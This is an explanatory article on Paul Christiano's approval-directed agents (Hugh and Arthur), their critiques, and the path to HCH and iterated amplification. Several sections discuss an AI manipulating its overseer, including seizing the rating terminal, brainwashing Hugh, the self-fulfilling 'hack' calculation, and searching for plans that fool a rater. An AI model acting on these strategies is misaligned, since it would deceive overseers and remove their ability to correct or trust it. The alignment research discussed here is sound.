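# Hugh and Arthur: Paul Christiano's thought experiment about approval-directed AI agents

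## Who are Hugh and Arthur, and how does Arthur differ from an AI with a goal?

Hugh and Arthur are characters in a thought experiment about how an artificial intelligence might decide what to do. Hugh is a person, and Arthur is an AI that works for him and picks each action by predicting how highly Hugh would rate it. Paul Christiano, an American researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want), invented them for the essay "Approval-directed agents", published on Medium on 1 December 2014. The same text appears as *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a wiki where Christiano and his critics continued to argue about similar ideas.

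Christiano reposted the essay in November 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment researchers. By then he had a larger proposal for training safe AI, which he set out in a sequence of essays called *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018). The essay about Hugh and Arthur opens the second part of the sequence, on basic intuitions.

Christiano wrote the essay in response to a worry about goal-directed agents, which choose actions by how well they expect the outcomes to serve an objective. If machines as clever as people pursue their own objectives, those objectives may shape the future as much as human ones do. Most people thinking about AI safety in 2014 therefore asked how to give such machines the right goals. Outsiders often asked why anyone would give an AI goals at all. Christiano had usually argued against them because he saw good reasons to expect goal-directed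 machines, but in this essay he took their question seriously and described a machine that might work without goals.

### Arthur's rule

Arthur estimates "the expected rating Hugh would give each action if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls such an agent approval-directed, and he calls Hugh its overseer. The expected rating is the average of the ratings Arthur thinks possible, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. If he gives a 70 percent chance to a rating of 0.9 and a 30 percent chance to 0.2, the expected rating is 0.69.

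Hugh hardly ever hands out these ratings in fact. Arthur predicts them. Christiano's plainest version assumes an AI that can put a probability on any English sentence. Arthur supposes that Hugh understood the current situation, that someone asked him how good a certain action was on a scale from 0 to 1, and that Hugh had a few hours to make up his mind. What would he answer? Arthur runs through the available actions with this question and takes the winner. (Christiano also sketched a harder version, in which Arthur has to learn what approval is from examples of Hugh's ratings.)

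The time is deliberately limited to a few hours. A man who thinks about one decision for a thousand years may end up with different priorities, or convinced that he lives in a simulation, which probably won't happen if he thinks about it for an afternoon at his own desk.

Prediction is also the only way to get enough ratings. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a recent attempt to separate the idea from Christiano's later training methods, Steven Byrnes (2026) points out that a person going about his day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. An AI workforce large enough to matter would need billions or trillions of judgments, far more than anyone could hire people to make. So Arthur needs a learned model of Hugh's judgment. It then matters a great deal what Arthur does when the model's prediction differs from Hugh's actual judgment, which Byrnes considers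 an unsolved problem.

### Why Arthur is only as good as the weaker of the two

If Arthur's predictions are good, no other way of choosing would earn him higher ratings, but Christiano warns that this doesn't make his choices the best ones. In chess, Arthur makes the moves Hugh would think are good, whereas an ideal player makes moves that are good. Suppose a queen sacrifice wins by force in twenty moves, but Hugh would still call it a blunder after studying the board for an afternoon. Arthur won't play it, even if he has seen the win himself. Hugh's insight into a position also doesn't help if Arthur can't predict it. Because an action has to look good to both of them, the lesser of their two abilities determines the quality of the decision.

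Christiano gives several reasons for Hugh to use Arthur instead of playing the game himself. The simplest is that it saves labor. Because the rating is hypothetical, Hugh can oversee any number of Arthurs while he lies on the beach, and in many cases saving labor is all people want from automation. The hypothetical Hugh can also spend longer on each decision than would be worthwhile for the real Hugh, and Arthur can imagine him with powerful computers, a staff of assistants, or hindsight. Christiano adds that Hugh's abilities can grow over time with Arthur's help.

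His most interesting reason is that Hugh could rate decisions much smaller than chess moves, such as which lines of play the program should explore next. He may judge these perfectly well. If Arthur makes billions of such choices a second, and each is the one Hugh would have settled on after careful thought, the whole system can be far smarter than Hugh, even though his judgment limits each choice. Christiano accepts that the system's final moves may then be too subtle for Hugh to follow.

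Whether good small steps add up in this way is an empirical question, and Byrnes gives a case where it is hard to see how they could. An AI working on futuristic nanotechnology considers whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up. The imagined Hugh doesn't know what the words mean and couldn't find out in a few hours at his desk.

Christiano himself acknowledged the demand on Hugh. In *Act based agents*, a later essay on Arbital, he placed Arthur in a wider class of agents that are guided by what the user wants done next. He also included imitation learners, which take the action the user would tell them to take, and narrow value learners, which take the action the user would prefer. All of them, he wrote, have only as much foresight as the user, who must be roughly their intellectual peer. He thought it enough for the user to be "within striking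 distance", so that a person might need a few days to evaluate a decision an AI makes in seconds. The user could also consult other AIs or defer to trusted experts. Byrnes's nanotechnologist is a case where the user is no longer within striking distance.

### The bridge

Hugh could give 1 to the best action and 0 to all the others, instead of using the full scale from 0 to 1. Christiano says this works in simple environments, but it fails when Arthur is uncertain and believes that Hugh is not.

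Arthur comes to a bridge that he thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and he thinks Hugh knows for sure whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the right action 1 and the wrong action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, and stopping has 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so Arthur drives across. He would also drive across if the chance of collapse were 40 percent, since the expected ratings would be 0.6 for driving and 0.4 for stopping. Under these ratings, he chooses the action more likely to be right, regardless of what happens if he is wrong.

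Even if Hugh rates needless caution more generously, Arthur will still drive unless that rating is almost 1. Suppose Hugh still gives 0 for driving onto a bridge that falls and 1 for the correct choice in either case, but gives *r* for stopping at a bridge that would have held. Stopping then has an expected rating of 0.99*r* + 0.01, which is higher than the 0.99 for driving only when *r* is above 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. If Hugh gives needless caution a 0.9, thinking this is generous, Arthur still drives, because stopping has an expected rating of only 0.901.

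Christiano offers two remedies and suggests that Hugh use both:

- Hugh can rate the decision by what Arthur knew when he made it. Driving then earns a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe, and an Arthur who is guessing can expect a bad rating whether or not the bridge holds.
- Hugh can let the ratings follow the stakes, with a very bad rating for wrongly driving across and a small deduction for too much caution. On a scale that stops at 0 this takes some care. If a fatal crash is a 0, a pointless delay has to sit within about a hundredth of full marks.

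Both are easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities he has in view.

With the second kind of rating, Arthur behaves at the bridge just as a goal-directed agent with Hugh's values would. Both weight how bad each outcome is by how likely it is, and stop the car.

### Judging actions and judging outcomes

An early commenter on the essay doubted that the two kinds of agent really differ, arguing that people approve of actions only as steps toward something they want. If Arthur proposes to move his foot, the proposal will mean nothing to Hugh however long he thinks about it, even if the movement is the first step of a walk across the room to release a deadly virus. The commenter thought Christiano had only moved the hard part of the problem, the complexity of human values, somewhere else.

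Christiano agreed with much of this. Hugh does have to reason about how well an action serves his goals, and the essay tells him to give the higher rating to the action with the better expected consequences. Arthur then has to reason about Hugh's judgments. Christiano replied that he was moving the complexity on purpose, into Arthur's predictions of what Hugh would approve.

That seems a fair answer to the charge of sleight of hand, because AI developers already work hard to improve prediction and nobody has to write down human values. The foot example is harder to answer. Hugh can rate a small movement sensibly only if he knows its purpose, so he has to see Arthur's reasons as well as his actions. Christiano included how to arrange this in his list of unfinished details.

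Christiano also did not claim to know exactly where approval-direction ends and goal-direction begins. His essay on act-based agents returns to chess, where a player can have preferences about a move (castling looks best), its consequences (he doesn't want to lose the bishop), the game (he wants to win), the result of winning (people will respect his research team) and his life as a whole. Approval-direction stays near the beginning of this series, and goal-direction goes toward the end. Many things change along the series, and Christiano said he could not tell which change was the important one.

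Christiano did claim three advantages for staying near the beginning. One is that the overseer can be less wise. He thought the most credible plans for giving a powerful AI a goal used what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "indirect normativity", which means describing what is good by describing how to find out what is good. But an overseer who judges outcomes has to be able, at least in principle, to evaluate the entire future of the universe, and no one knows how to specify such a person. An overseer who judges Arthur's next action can start out as an ordinary human with a simple AI.

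About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction* on Arbital, Christiano explained why the smaller task is so much easier. Suppose an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Someone who reflected for long enough could learn which. But to steer Arthur well, Hugh only has to work out which box is the better bet given what Arthur knows and how long Arthur has to think. As long as Hugh has at least as much evidence and time as Arthur, predicting Hugh's opinion serves Arthur as well as predicting the diamond's location. Hugh therefore doesn't need to be omniscient, but he does need to know everything Arthur knows, which is a lot if Arthur has read every physics paper.

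The second advantage is that Arthur's designers avoid what Christiano calls lock-in. An AI with a slightly wrong goal may never correct it, because it would judge any correction by that same goal. The same holds for less obvious design choices, such as the AI's theory of how to make decisions, its starting assumptions about the world, or its attitude toward infinite quantities. Arthur commits himself to very little. If one of his working assumptions implied that he should do something repugnant, Hugh would give that action a low rating and Arthur would not take it. Arthur can revise his own reasoning, and even replace his overseer, if Hugh would approve. If Hugh has firmly told him to shut down and would rate shutting down higher than staying on, Arthur shuts down, even if he believes he could do more good by staying on.

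Christiano acknowledged that, although an Arthur like this acts cautiously, approval-direction doesn't explain how a reasoner should doubt its own reasoning and leaves Hugh to work that out.

### Does Arthur fail gracefully?

The third advantage, which is disputed, is that Arthur should "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and looks at actions only superficially before rating them, Arthur becomes as careless as Hugh rather than pursuing a distorted version of Hugh's values. Somebody soon notices, unless Hugh has gone out of his way to approve of actions that hide the problem. By contrast, an AI with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has a reason to conceal the fault, because they would fix it if they knew.

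If Arthur had a false picture of Hugh, that would be more worrying than apathy, and Christiano considered this case in his essay on act-based agents. He argued that even a very crude model of humans is enough to rule out the worst behavior. An AI needs only the vaguest idea of people to guess that killing the user is something the user would not approve of, do, or want. He pictured the right behavior as the center of a huge crater of good-enough behaviors. An AI anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating him, which brings it to the center over time.

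Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and a persistent critic of Christiano's optimism, did not believe in the crater. Christiano summarized the objection in comments preserved on Arbital. An AI predicting a human might generalize that humans approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, but use a theory of utility or probability slightly different from the human one. In some unusual case, that theory would recommend killing the users, and the AI would conclude that they would approve. Christiano was "not impressed". He argued that a human would find this prediction comically bad, and that an AI could avoid it by understanding how what people say relates to what they do. For example, someone who says that an action would be a catastrophic mistake is not going to take it. He also argued that the AI only has to notice when it is unsure about a strange case, rather than get the case right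 at the first attempt.

Yudkowsky (2015) explained why a prediction can be comical to a human and still be reasonable for a machine. He was discussing a related design, an AI that replaces its user's instructions with predictions of them. In his example, a human can see inside ten barrels and the AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red", and the human is appalled. Nothing in the AI's data indicated white. Yudkowsky meant the barrels' contents to stand for philosophical questions on which a person's earlier answers do not settle the later ones.

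His second example is less tidy and perhaps more troubling. Suppose a human would make some important remark about once in a hundred rounds of instructions. On any given round, the best single prediction is that the human won't make it. An AI that makes the best single prediction every time will leave the remark out of all hundred rounds, and the omission could be a disaster.

Killing the user is a favorable case for Christiano because people have discussed it at length and their views are on record. Yudkowsky's barrels represent cases with no such record, where Christiano's defense has to rest on the AI's awareness of its own ignorance. That defense has some force. After nine reds in a row, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 10/11 that the tenth will be red, which leaves a doubt of about 9 percent. At the bridge, a doubt of 1 percent was enough to stop the car once Hugh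 had set the ratings properly. An Arthur who tracks his doubts honestly, and whose Hugh rates recklessness harshly, would ask before opening the tenth barrel. Yudkowsky's examples are a problem for an Arthur who acts on his single best guess or doesn't realize that he has moved on to a new barrel.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, gave a different argument for graceful failure. His *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* (Turner, 2019) reviews a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes that an AI should be uncertain about human preferences and learn them as it goes. Turner worried that this scheme needs too many parts to be right at once. For example, the AI must identify the human whose preferences it is learning and know how that human makes mistakes. He quoted Arthur's rule as an example of an intuitively more robust design. Arthur follows a predictor of approval at each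 step, and no one has shaped him to maximize a reward signal. Turner thought that errors in the predictor would almost certainly not turn Arthur against human interests. A commenter objected that Arthur too must start from a correct model of the human and must learn what it means to consider something "at length". Turner replied that mistakes there would make Arthur perform worse but would not cause disaster.

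The second half of Arthur's rule is a problem for this defense, because it has him search for the action with the highest expected rating. Ryan Carey, another commenter on the act-based essay in Arbital, pointed out that if an AI draws its actions from the range of things people ordinarily do, an action close to a good one is probably all right, but an AI that searches for the top score will tend to find the odd cases where the score is wrong.

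The claim that Arthur fails gracefully is believable if he has few actions to choose from, but much less so if he can write anything he likes. If the predictor wildly overrates one action in a million, an Arthur who picks from ten actions will meet such an error about once in 100,000 decisions. An Arthur who picks from a billion possible paragraphs of text will have about a thousand of these errors among his options every time, and under his rule he will take one. Turner came to agree in 2022. He still expected little trouble from a small set of actions, but he now thought that if the set was rich enough to include three-paragraph English texts, a smart approval-directed agent would find the harmful ones and exploit them.

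Christiano ended with a list of worries, including three he called his biggest. One was whether approval-directed agents are generally as useful as goal-directed ones or need an extremely powerful overseer to keep up. Another was whether programmers can define such an agent by examples or must first share a vocabulary with it. He was cautiously optimistic about both. The third, which he thought most important, was whether anyone can realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behavior internally. He guessed that this would depend on how AI developed.

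## Does Arthur have a hidden goal, and would he manipulate Hugh?

Several readers objected that Arthur does have a goal. He always takes the action with the highest expected rating, so he seems to be maximizing Hugh's approval. After Christiano reposted the essay in 2018, one reader quoted this step and asked whether the point hadn't been to avoid such goal-directed behavior. If Arthur wants high ratings, he could get them by deceiving Hugh.

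In *Possibility of act-based agents*, a set of notes on the debate, Issa Rice distinguishes this objection from a version about Arthur's thinking. In this version, the best way to predict Hugh might be to build reasoners inside Arthur that have their own goals, and these could eventually overpower the approval-directed layer around them.

Christiano raised a milder form of this concern in the original essay on Arbital. Arthur has to decide which calculations to run when he predicts Hugh's ratings. If he runs one because it will help him predict well, he is pursuing good predictions as a goal, and only his outward behavior is approval-directed.

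### Approval for each step of thought

Christiano's answer is internal approval-direction, which applies the approval rule to Arthur's own steps of reasoning. Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would highly rate the decision to run it. Christiano argues that if Hugh's judgments are coherent, steps that Hugh rates highly will add up to behavior he approves of, just as steps that each serve a goal add up to behavior that serves it.

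Christiano thought an Arthur who is approval-directed inside might even be better for Hugh than one who maximizes Hugh's approval. Suppose Hugh overrates certain actions because he doesn't understand them. An Arthur who only wants high ratings will find those actions and take them. An Arthur who is approval-directed inside would first have to decide to look for Hugh's blind spots, and Hugh would give that decision a low rating.

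This seems to start a regress, because working out whether Hugh would approve of a calculation takes further calculation. Christiano says the regress stops where the program stops deliberating and just executes its next instruction, such as moving data from register A to register B. The same happens in goal-directed programs. A programmer picks a rule of thumb because it tends to serve the goal, and the program then follows the rule without referring to the goal. Arthur's rules of thumb would instead tend to produce actions Hugh approves of.

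Christiano gave the example of a function he had written that used a crude heuristic to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimization. He could instead have labeled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his answer. The model could then choose a method, or request more examples from him when its prediction was uncertain.

One reader objected that each level in such a scheme solves the problem for the level above but then has the same problem itself. Christiano replied that the problem arises only if a goal-directed level lies beneath the lowest approval-directed one. His reply is fair in principle, but the scheme requires ratings for many internal steps, which people must supply or train a model to supply.

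In his Arbital essay on abstract approval-direction, Christiano compared two ways of organizing such an agent's internal decisions. Each decision can have its own approval function, or all of them can aim at a high rating for the agent's final action. He preferred separate functions, but he acknowledged that if the heuristics standing in for them are too crude, the agent may end up pursuing a high final rating anyway. Arthur would then have an internal goal, though it would last only for a single action.

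Christiano didn't think this was dangerous, because a mistake in the agent's internal idea of a goal would have little time to do harm, and Hugh would give any resulting bad action a low score. The best counterexample he could find was someone blackmailing Arthur's memory-management unit into forgetting a critical fact. In the comments on the 2014 essay, he said his largest concern was whether approval-directed parts would produce an approval-directed whole. He said this might be more brittle than building a goal-directed whole from goal-directed parts.

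### Could a blind search produce Arthur?

All this supposes that somebody designs Arthur's internal steps. Developers could instead search through many possible agents, treating each as a black box and keeping those that behave well in tests. In 2014 Christiano thought such a search probably could not yield an approval-directed agent, for three reasons:

- There is little data on what people approve of.
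- Developers would have no control over the agent's internal behavior. He expected the search to favor agents that pursue a goal, namely a high score on whatever test of approval-direction the developers used.
- An agent that maximizes approval in tests need not do so elsewhere. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they are not reliable maximizers of offspring.

He pointed out that the lack of data and the gap between tests and later behavior would also be problems for anyone trying to give an AI good goals. The goal of scoring well is more specific to Arthur and is the hidden goal the objectors had in mind.

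Christiano later withdrew the conclusion. In a note added to the essay, apparently by 2016, he wrote that approval-directed agents could probably be built from powerful black-box search or stochastic gradient descent, which trains a neural network by many small adjustments that reduce its errors. His main priority had become handling this case or understanding exactly what the obstruction was. If his original conclusion had been right, Arthur would be of mostly historical interest, since developers train today's leading models by gradient descent. But he gave no argument for the change in the note, and a developer who selects agents by their score may still get an agent whose goal is the score.

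### Learning approval from examples

In another note Christiano said that the version of Arthur closest to systems trained this way is the one that learns from examples. Nobody tells this Arthur what approval means. He has only his observations and whatever ratings Hugh has entered, and he works in a loop:

1. At time step *T*, Arthur predicts approval[*T*](*a*), the rating for action *a* at that step, for each action he could take.
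2. He takes the action with the highest expected value.
3. The clock moves on to *T* + 1, and he records what his sensors show.
4. If Hugh wishes, he enters a rating for any action at any time step, including actions Arthur didn't take. Arthur updates his model and starts again.

If Arthur is clever enough, he learns that approval[*T*](*a*) refers to whatever Hugh will enter afterwards. Christiano compared him to AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts the reward it will receive and takes the actions that maximize it. AIXI has a strong incentive to seize control of its reward, but Christiano wrote that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate" Hugh's judgments.

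Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on decision theory, doubted this in the comments. Arthur seemed to him a lot like an AIXI that cares only about the next reward. Such an agent could still learn that the best-rated action is to take over the terminal where Hugh types his ratings and enter a perfect score. Christiano replied that an AIXI this short-sighted would attempt a takeover only if it could succeed in a single step, which he found a lot less scary.

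Wei Dai answered that one step might be enough. Arthur could immediately disable the terminal with a network attack, then take as long as he liked to get access and enter the rating. Or he could show Hugh an argument that would leave Hugh with alien values and a high opinion of Arthur.

Christiano replied that an action can affect its own rating in two ways. Choosing the action determines which of Hugh's ratings applies, and the action may also change Hugh. A one-step AIXI counts both effects, but Arthur counts only the first, because he compares all his actions under the same expectation about Hugh.

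In Christiano's example, action X would cause Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. For illustration, suppose Hugh normally rates X 0.5 and Y 0.6, and after X he would rate them 0.7 and 0.8. AIXI would get 0.7 for doing X and 0.6 for doing Y, so it does X. Arthur may not know which set of ratings Hugh will use, but Y is rated higher in both, so Arthur does Y.

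A real hack is harder, because it could reverse Hugh's preferences. Christiano considered an Arthur with just two actions, NULL (do nothing) and HACK (take over Hugh's judgment). He gave no figures, so the ones below are invented:

| | Rating for NULL | Rating for HACK |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hugh after a hack | 0.2 | 1.0 |

One-step AIXI expects a rating of 0.9 from an unhacked Hugh if it does nothing and 1.0 from a hacked Hugh if it hacks him, so it hacks him. Arthur first estimates the probability *p* that the Hugh entering the ratings has been hacked. The expected rating is then 0.9(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p* for doing nothing (NULL) and 0.1(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p* for hacking (HACK). These are equal at *p* = 0.5, and Arthur hacks Hugh if *p* is higher.

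(Christiano's comment has the weights the other way round, with the probability of a hack multiplying the unhacked Hugh's ratings. This looks like a slip. With those weights Arthur would hack only if he thought a hack unlikely, whereas the comment goes on to say that he hacks if the probability is high enough.)

Arthur is the only possible hacker here, so *p* is his estimate of the chance that he himself will hack. If he puts it at 10 percent, NULL scores 0.83 and HACK scores 0.19, so he does nothing. If he puts it at 90 percent, HACK scores 0.91 and NULL scores 0.27, so he hacks. Both predictions are self-fulfilling, and Christiano found it hard to know which would prevail. He thought lower-level parts of the agent would have to determine the outcome. He had already described a similar loop, in which Arthur escapes because he expects his future self to escape and enter ratings that favor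 escaping.

"No effort" was therefore too strong, as Wei Dai said. Still, Arthur is safer than the one-step AIXI, which hacks whenever hacking yields a higher reward. Christiano relied more on two other protections. Arthur's actions can be so small that no single one contains a whole attack, and Hugh's approval can be defined as the rating he would give if the action didn't happen. Under that definition, Arthur ignores the rating a hacked Hugh would give and compares 0.9 with 0.1.

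### The wrong Hugh

The essay lists further cases, most of which it calls obscure, where Arthur might deceive Hugh because of a mistake about who the overseer is. If Hugh accidentally points Arthur at another intelligent overseer, that overseer has a reason to approve only of actions that look reasonable to Hugh. Otherwise Hugh would notice the problem and fix it, and the overseer would lose its influence.

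Christiano thought a botched definition of Hugh would hardly ever pick out another intelligence by chance. But he thought such problems were particularly likely if Arthur learns from examples. Someone else might gain access to the terminal and enter forged ratings, and expecting those ratings could be enough to change Arthur's behavior. In the worst case, that change gives the forger access to the terminal.

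Arthur might also believe that he is in a simulation run by someone who wants to manipulate his behavior. Or the simplest explanation of Hugh's past ratings might be a program that mimics Hugh to gain influence over Arthur. In all these cases Arthur follows his rule correctly, but the ratings he predicts aren't Hugh's. Asking what the overseer would say if the action didn't happen doesn't fix this.

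### Asking the Hugh of today

The second of Christiano's protections is central to a later account of why Arthur might be safe, which alignment researcher Abram Demski gave in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). Demski began with agents like AIXI, which have an incentive to hack the system that gives them rewards. He called this the easy problem of wireheading because it has a known solution. The agent can judge each plan by its current utility function, instead of predicting what that function will output later. It then sees no advantage in rewriting the function.

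The hard problem arises when the agent's utility depends on how much a human likes the plan. However that quantity is defined, the agent can usually manipulate it. Demski suggested that approval-directed agents avoid this by putting the human inside the loop that evaluates plans. In Byrnes's restatement, the present human judges the plan "brainwash the human" and hates it, no matter how happy he would be afterwards.

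By contrast, the Arthur who learns from examples predicts what Hugh will type later, so he could take into account the possibility that Hugh will be hacked by then.

Demski saw two difficulties. The first is trusting a learned model of Hugh's judgment. The essay on Arbital describes a partial safeguard in which Hugh sometimes makes Arthur consult him when the stakes are high, even if Arthur already knows the answer, so that Arthur also asks when he only thinks he knows. The second difficulty is competing with systems that plan ahead, which Byrnes's nanotechnology example illustrates.

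Demski also warned that people tend to keep adding such patches until a change in perspective makes them all unnecessary, and then find themselves "making entirely new patches on a higher level".

### Pride in one's honesty

In the same 2026 post, Byrnes argues that the trick already works in humans. He imagines a man called Alex who takes pride in his honesty. Alex's pride comes from his great admiration for someone Byrnes names Hugh, who thinks honesty is important. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and he might be sure that he could deceive Hugh into thinking him honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so he drops it before he can fool the real Hugh.

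Byrnes attributes this to a drive he calls "Approval Reward", a hypothesized part of the brain's innate reward system that makes people feel good when they see themselves as the kind of person that someone they admire would want them to be. His evidence is everyday experience. He allows that Alex might still deceive Hugh if other motives outweigh this one. This also depends on what Alex believes about Hugh, who may not care about honesty at all.

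If Byrnes is right about people, the analogy shows that a general intelligence can work this way, but not how to build one that does so reliably. One commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. Byrnes replied that his post "contains no plan for technical AGI alignment" and that he doesn't have one. He is looking for one and treats human pride as a case study.

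### Searching for Hugh's mistakes

Even the Hugh of today has to look at what Arthur proposes. One reader of the repost imagined a simulated Hugh who reads a description of each option and registers his approval on a dial. The reader argued that a search over long sequences of actions would find one whose description brainwashes him. Christiano replied that Arthur searches over single actions, and that the harm would come from reading the description, since carrying out the sequence need not cause any. But he had already conceded on Arbital that an agent trained on real people's ratings might optimize its actions so that viewing them distorts a person's judgment. He added that some researchers regarded this as a deal-breaker.

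Turner changed his mind in 2022 because of a broader worry that an agent looking for highly rated plans is also looking for plans that fool the rater. He compared two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard, so he has a reason to look for things she would misjudge.

Demski's solution doesn't help here, because the second child already consults his present model of his mother. Turner said he was not talking about tampering. Even if the rater were an imagined Albert Einstein who thought about each plan for a while, the agent would still look for plans that Einstein gets wrong. Turner was about 95 percent confident that nobody would train a rater secure against an equally smart agent, and about 90 percent confident even if the rater was reasonably smarter than the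 agent.

He contrasted this with ordinary choice, in which a person thinks of a few plans and takes the one that seems best. Such a person may misjudge a plan but doesn't search for the one he would misjudge most. Byrnes's Alex chooses this way, which may be part of why his imagined Hugh is hard to fool.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that the alternative has the same weakness. The mother has to instill the value of hard work, and she may get it slightly wrong. Her child might come to value challenging things that require hard work, keep signing up for harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. An AI that its trainers accidentally rewarded for pictures of diamonds would pursue pictures of diamonds just as determinedly.

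Shah also thought a rater could be good enough without being perfect. The rater could see all the reasoning behind a plan, and even the agent's whole training history. It could reject any plan that made the agent much smarter without improving the rater to match.

Turner answered that values needn't be exact, since an agent that cares about diamonds doesn't look for ways to fool itself about them. He and Shah never settled the matter. Turner said he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction he wanted to draw, and Shah could find no definition that counted against approval-directed agents without also counting against Turner's own sketch of an agent that values diamonds.

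Turner's criticism fits Arthur's rule as Christiano wrote it. Internal approval-direction would weaken the criticism, since Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for his own mistakes. Arthur would then resemble the child who cares about working hard, but the rule would no longer fully describe how he chooses. According to a comment that Rice collected, if Arthur doesn't simply take the top score, someone has to specify the mathematics he uses instead, or he may go back to taking the top score.

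Christiano responded to such worries by saying that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that generates the actions he rates. He granted that even a dumb process will find actions on which Hugh performs poorly if it searches far enough.

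## How did Hugh and Arthur lead to HCH and iterated amplification?

Arthur's decisions are limited by Hugh's judgment, so Arthur can be brilliant only if Hugh is. An obvious way to improve Hugh's judgment is to have Arthur imagine Hugh thinking for much longer. Christiano had earlier proposed something like this to define an AI's goals, but by 2014 he saw a danger in it.

Christiano allowed Hugh only a few hours of thought because thinking for a long time could change Hugh's priorities. A few hours of thought is also easier for Arthur to predict than a thousand years.

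Christiano wanted to improve this Hugh and Arthur together, in small steps. An ordinary Hugh starts with a simple Arthur, who helps him judge a little better, so he can then oversee a slightly better Arthur. Small changes are easier to predict than large ones, and Hugh has more help with each change than he had with the last. Christiano expected this process to reach the same result that long reflection was supposed to produce, as long as the early Hughs approve of more powerful overseers and can recognize a real improvement. The second condition is hard to meet, because a Hugh who mistakes a bad change for a good one passes the mistake on to his successors.

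### Hugh asks Arthur about Arthur

Christiano explained how this could work in a short follow-up on 21 December 2014. He called the process bootstrapping, and it goes like this:

1. Arthur considers an action. Its rating is what Hugh would say if, instead of taking the action, someone asked Hugh how he rates it.
2. Before he answers, Hugh can put questions to Arthur.
3. This second Arthur has to decide what to tell Hugh, and he picks the reply that Hugh would rate highest.
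4. To rate the replies, Hugh can consult a third Arthur, and so on.

Suppose Arthur is driving an 18-ton truck and comes to an old bridge with a posted limit of 20 tons. He can cross it or take a detour. Hugh knows nothing about bridges and would trust the sign, but he can ask a second Arthur how much the bridge will really hold. The second Arthur could repeat the posted figure or reply "14 tons", which he worked out from the latest inspection report.

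The second Arthur chooses a reply by predicting how Hugh would rate each one. Hugh can ask a third Arthur whether the inspectors found rust on the main girders, and the third Arthur points him to the page with the photographs, which Hugh can look at himself. So Hugh rates "14 tons" 0.9 and "20 tons" 0.2, and the second Arthur replies "14 tons". Back at the first level, Hugh compares 14 tons with the weight of the truck. He rates crossing 0.05 and the detour 0.9, and Arthur turns around. Hugh does this without learning any engineering, because he only has to judge things one step beyond what he can check.

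Nearly all these Hughs are predictions, but occasionally someone asks the real Hugh to rate an action Arthur has proposed, and Arthur uses the answer to train his model of Hugh's judgment. At first Arthur is a poor assistant, so the ratings are only as good as Hugh's unaided opinion. As the model improves, Hugh gets better advice and gives better ratings, which improve the model further. Christiano thought this could continue until the limit was set by the available technology rather than the overseer.

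### Hugh consults Hugh

Christiano wrote the next version, *Humans Consulting HCH*, in January 2016 and reposted it in 2018. It replaces Arthur with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and credited Yudkowsky with the idea of a recursive acronym.

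If H(Q, M) stands for the answer Hugh gives to question Q with the help of machine M, then HCH is a machine for which

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

for every question Q. Nobody rates anything here. Arthur looks for whatever Hugh would score highest, which might be something that fools him, whereas HCH just gives Hugh's answer. It also offers a way around the danger of long reflection. Each Hugh can stop after a day at his desk, while all the copies together do far more thinking than one person could do in a lifetime.

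One reader asked how the process ever stops. If Hugh answers a question by asking the machine, his copy will do the same, and nobody will do any work. Another reader suggested that Hugh should answer the questions he can and split the others into smaller ones. For example, he might see that he could prove a mathematical conjecture if he had three simpler results, so he asks for each of them separately. A copy working on the first may need three simpler results of his own, and somewhere further down a copy sees a proof and writes it out. Each copy then returns its proof to the copy that asked for it. The method is wasteful because copies in different branches may prove the same result thousands of times.

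If the questions don't get smaller, the equation may have more than one solution. A commenter imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into repeating it. If the machine gives every copy this answer, every copy repeats it, so the equation holds. The loop is self-fulfilling, as when Arthur hacks Hugh because he expects to. Christiano agreed that bad solutions could exist and said he wouldn't count on a method magically finding the good one.

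Christiano still thought HCH was the best precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. Since nobody can build a perfect imitation of Hugh, he also defined versions that use a prediction algorithm, or a learner trained to maximize Hugh's evaluation. These can't be more capable than the algorithm they use, and he didn't know whether they would be as capable. A more cautious Hugh also makes the system more likely to reflect his interests but less capable.

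The commenter who had raised the universal answer asked how much HCH could do if it had only ten levels, and each person had one day and could ask ten questions of the level below. Counting the person at the top as the first level, that comes to 1,111,111,111 days of work, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that this version could roughly get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also pass each other references to other messages. He added that most people weren't so optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough for anybody to become fluent in calculus.

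### From Hugh's ratings to a training method

In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano described the version that learns from evaluations. Most of the time, the system takes the action its learner proposes. Occasionally it sends a description of the action to a human operator, who scores it from −1 to 1. The operator can use as many automated assistants as he needs, each trained in the same way. The learner always acts as if the operator were going to score the action. A second learner can point out faults in the first one's proposal.

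Christiano stressed that a programmer could write this code straight away, but he didn't expect it to perform well in most areas. For example, training a drone on how well it flies is much easier than building one that can explain each motor movement to an operator.

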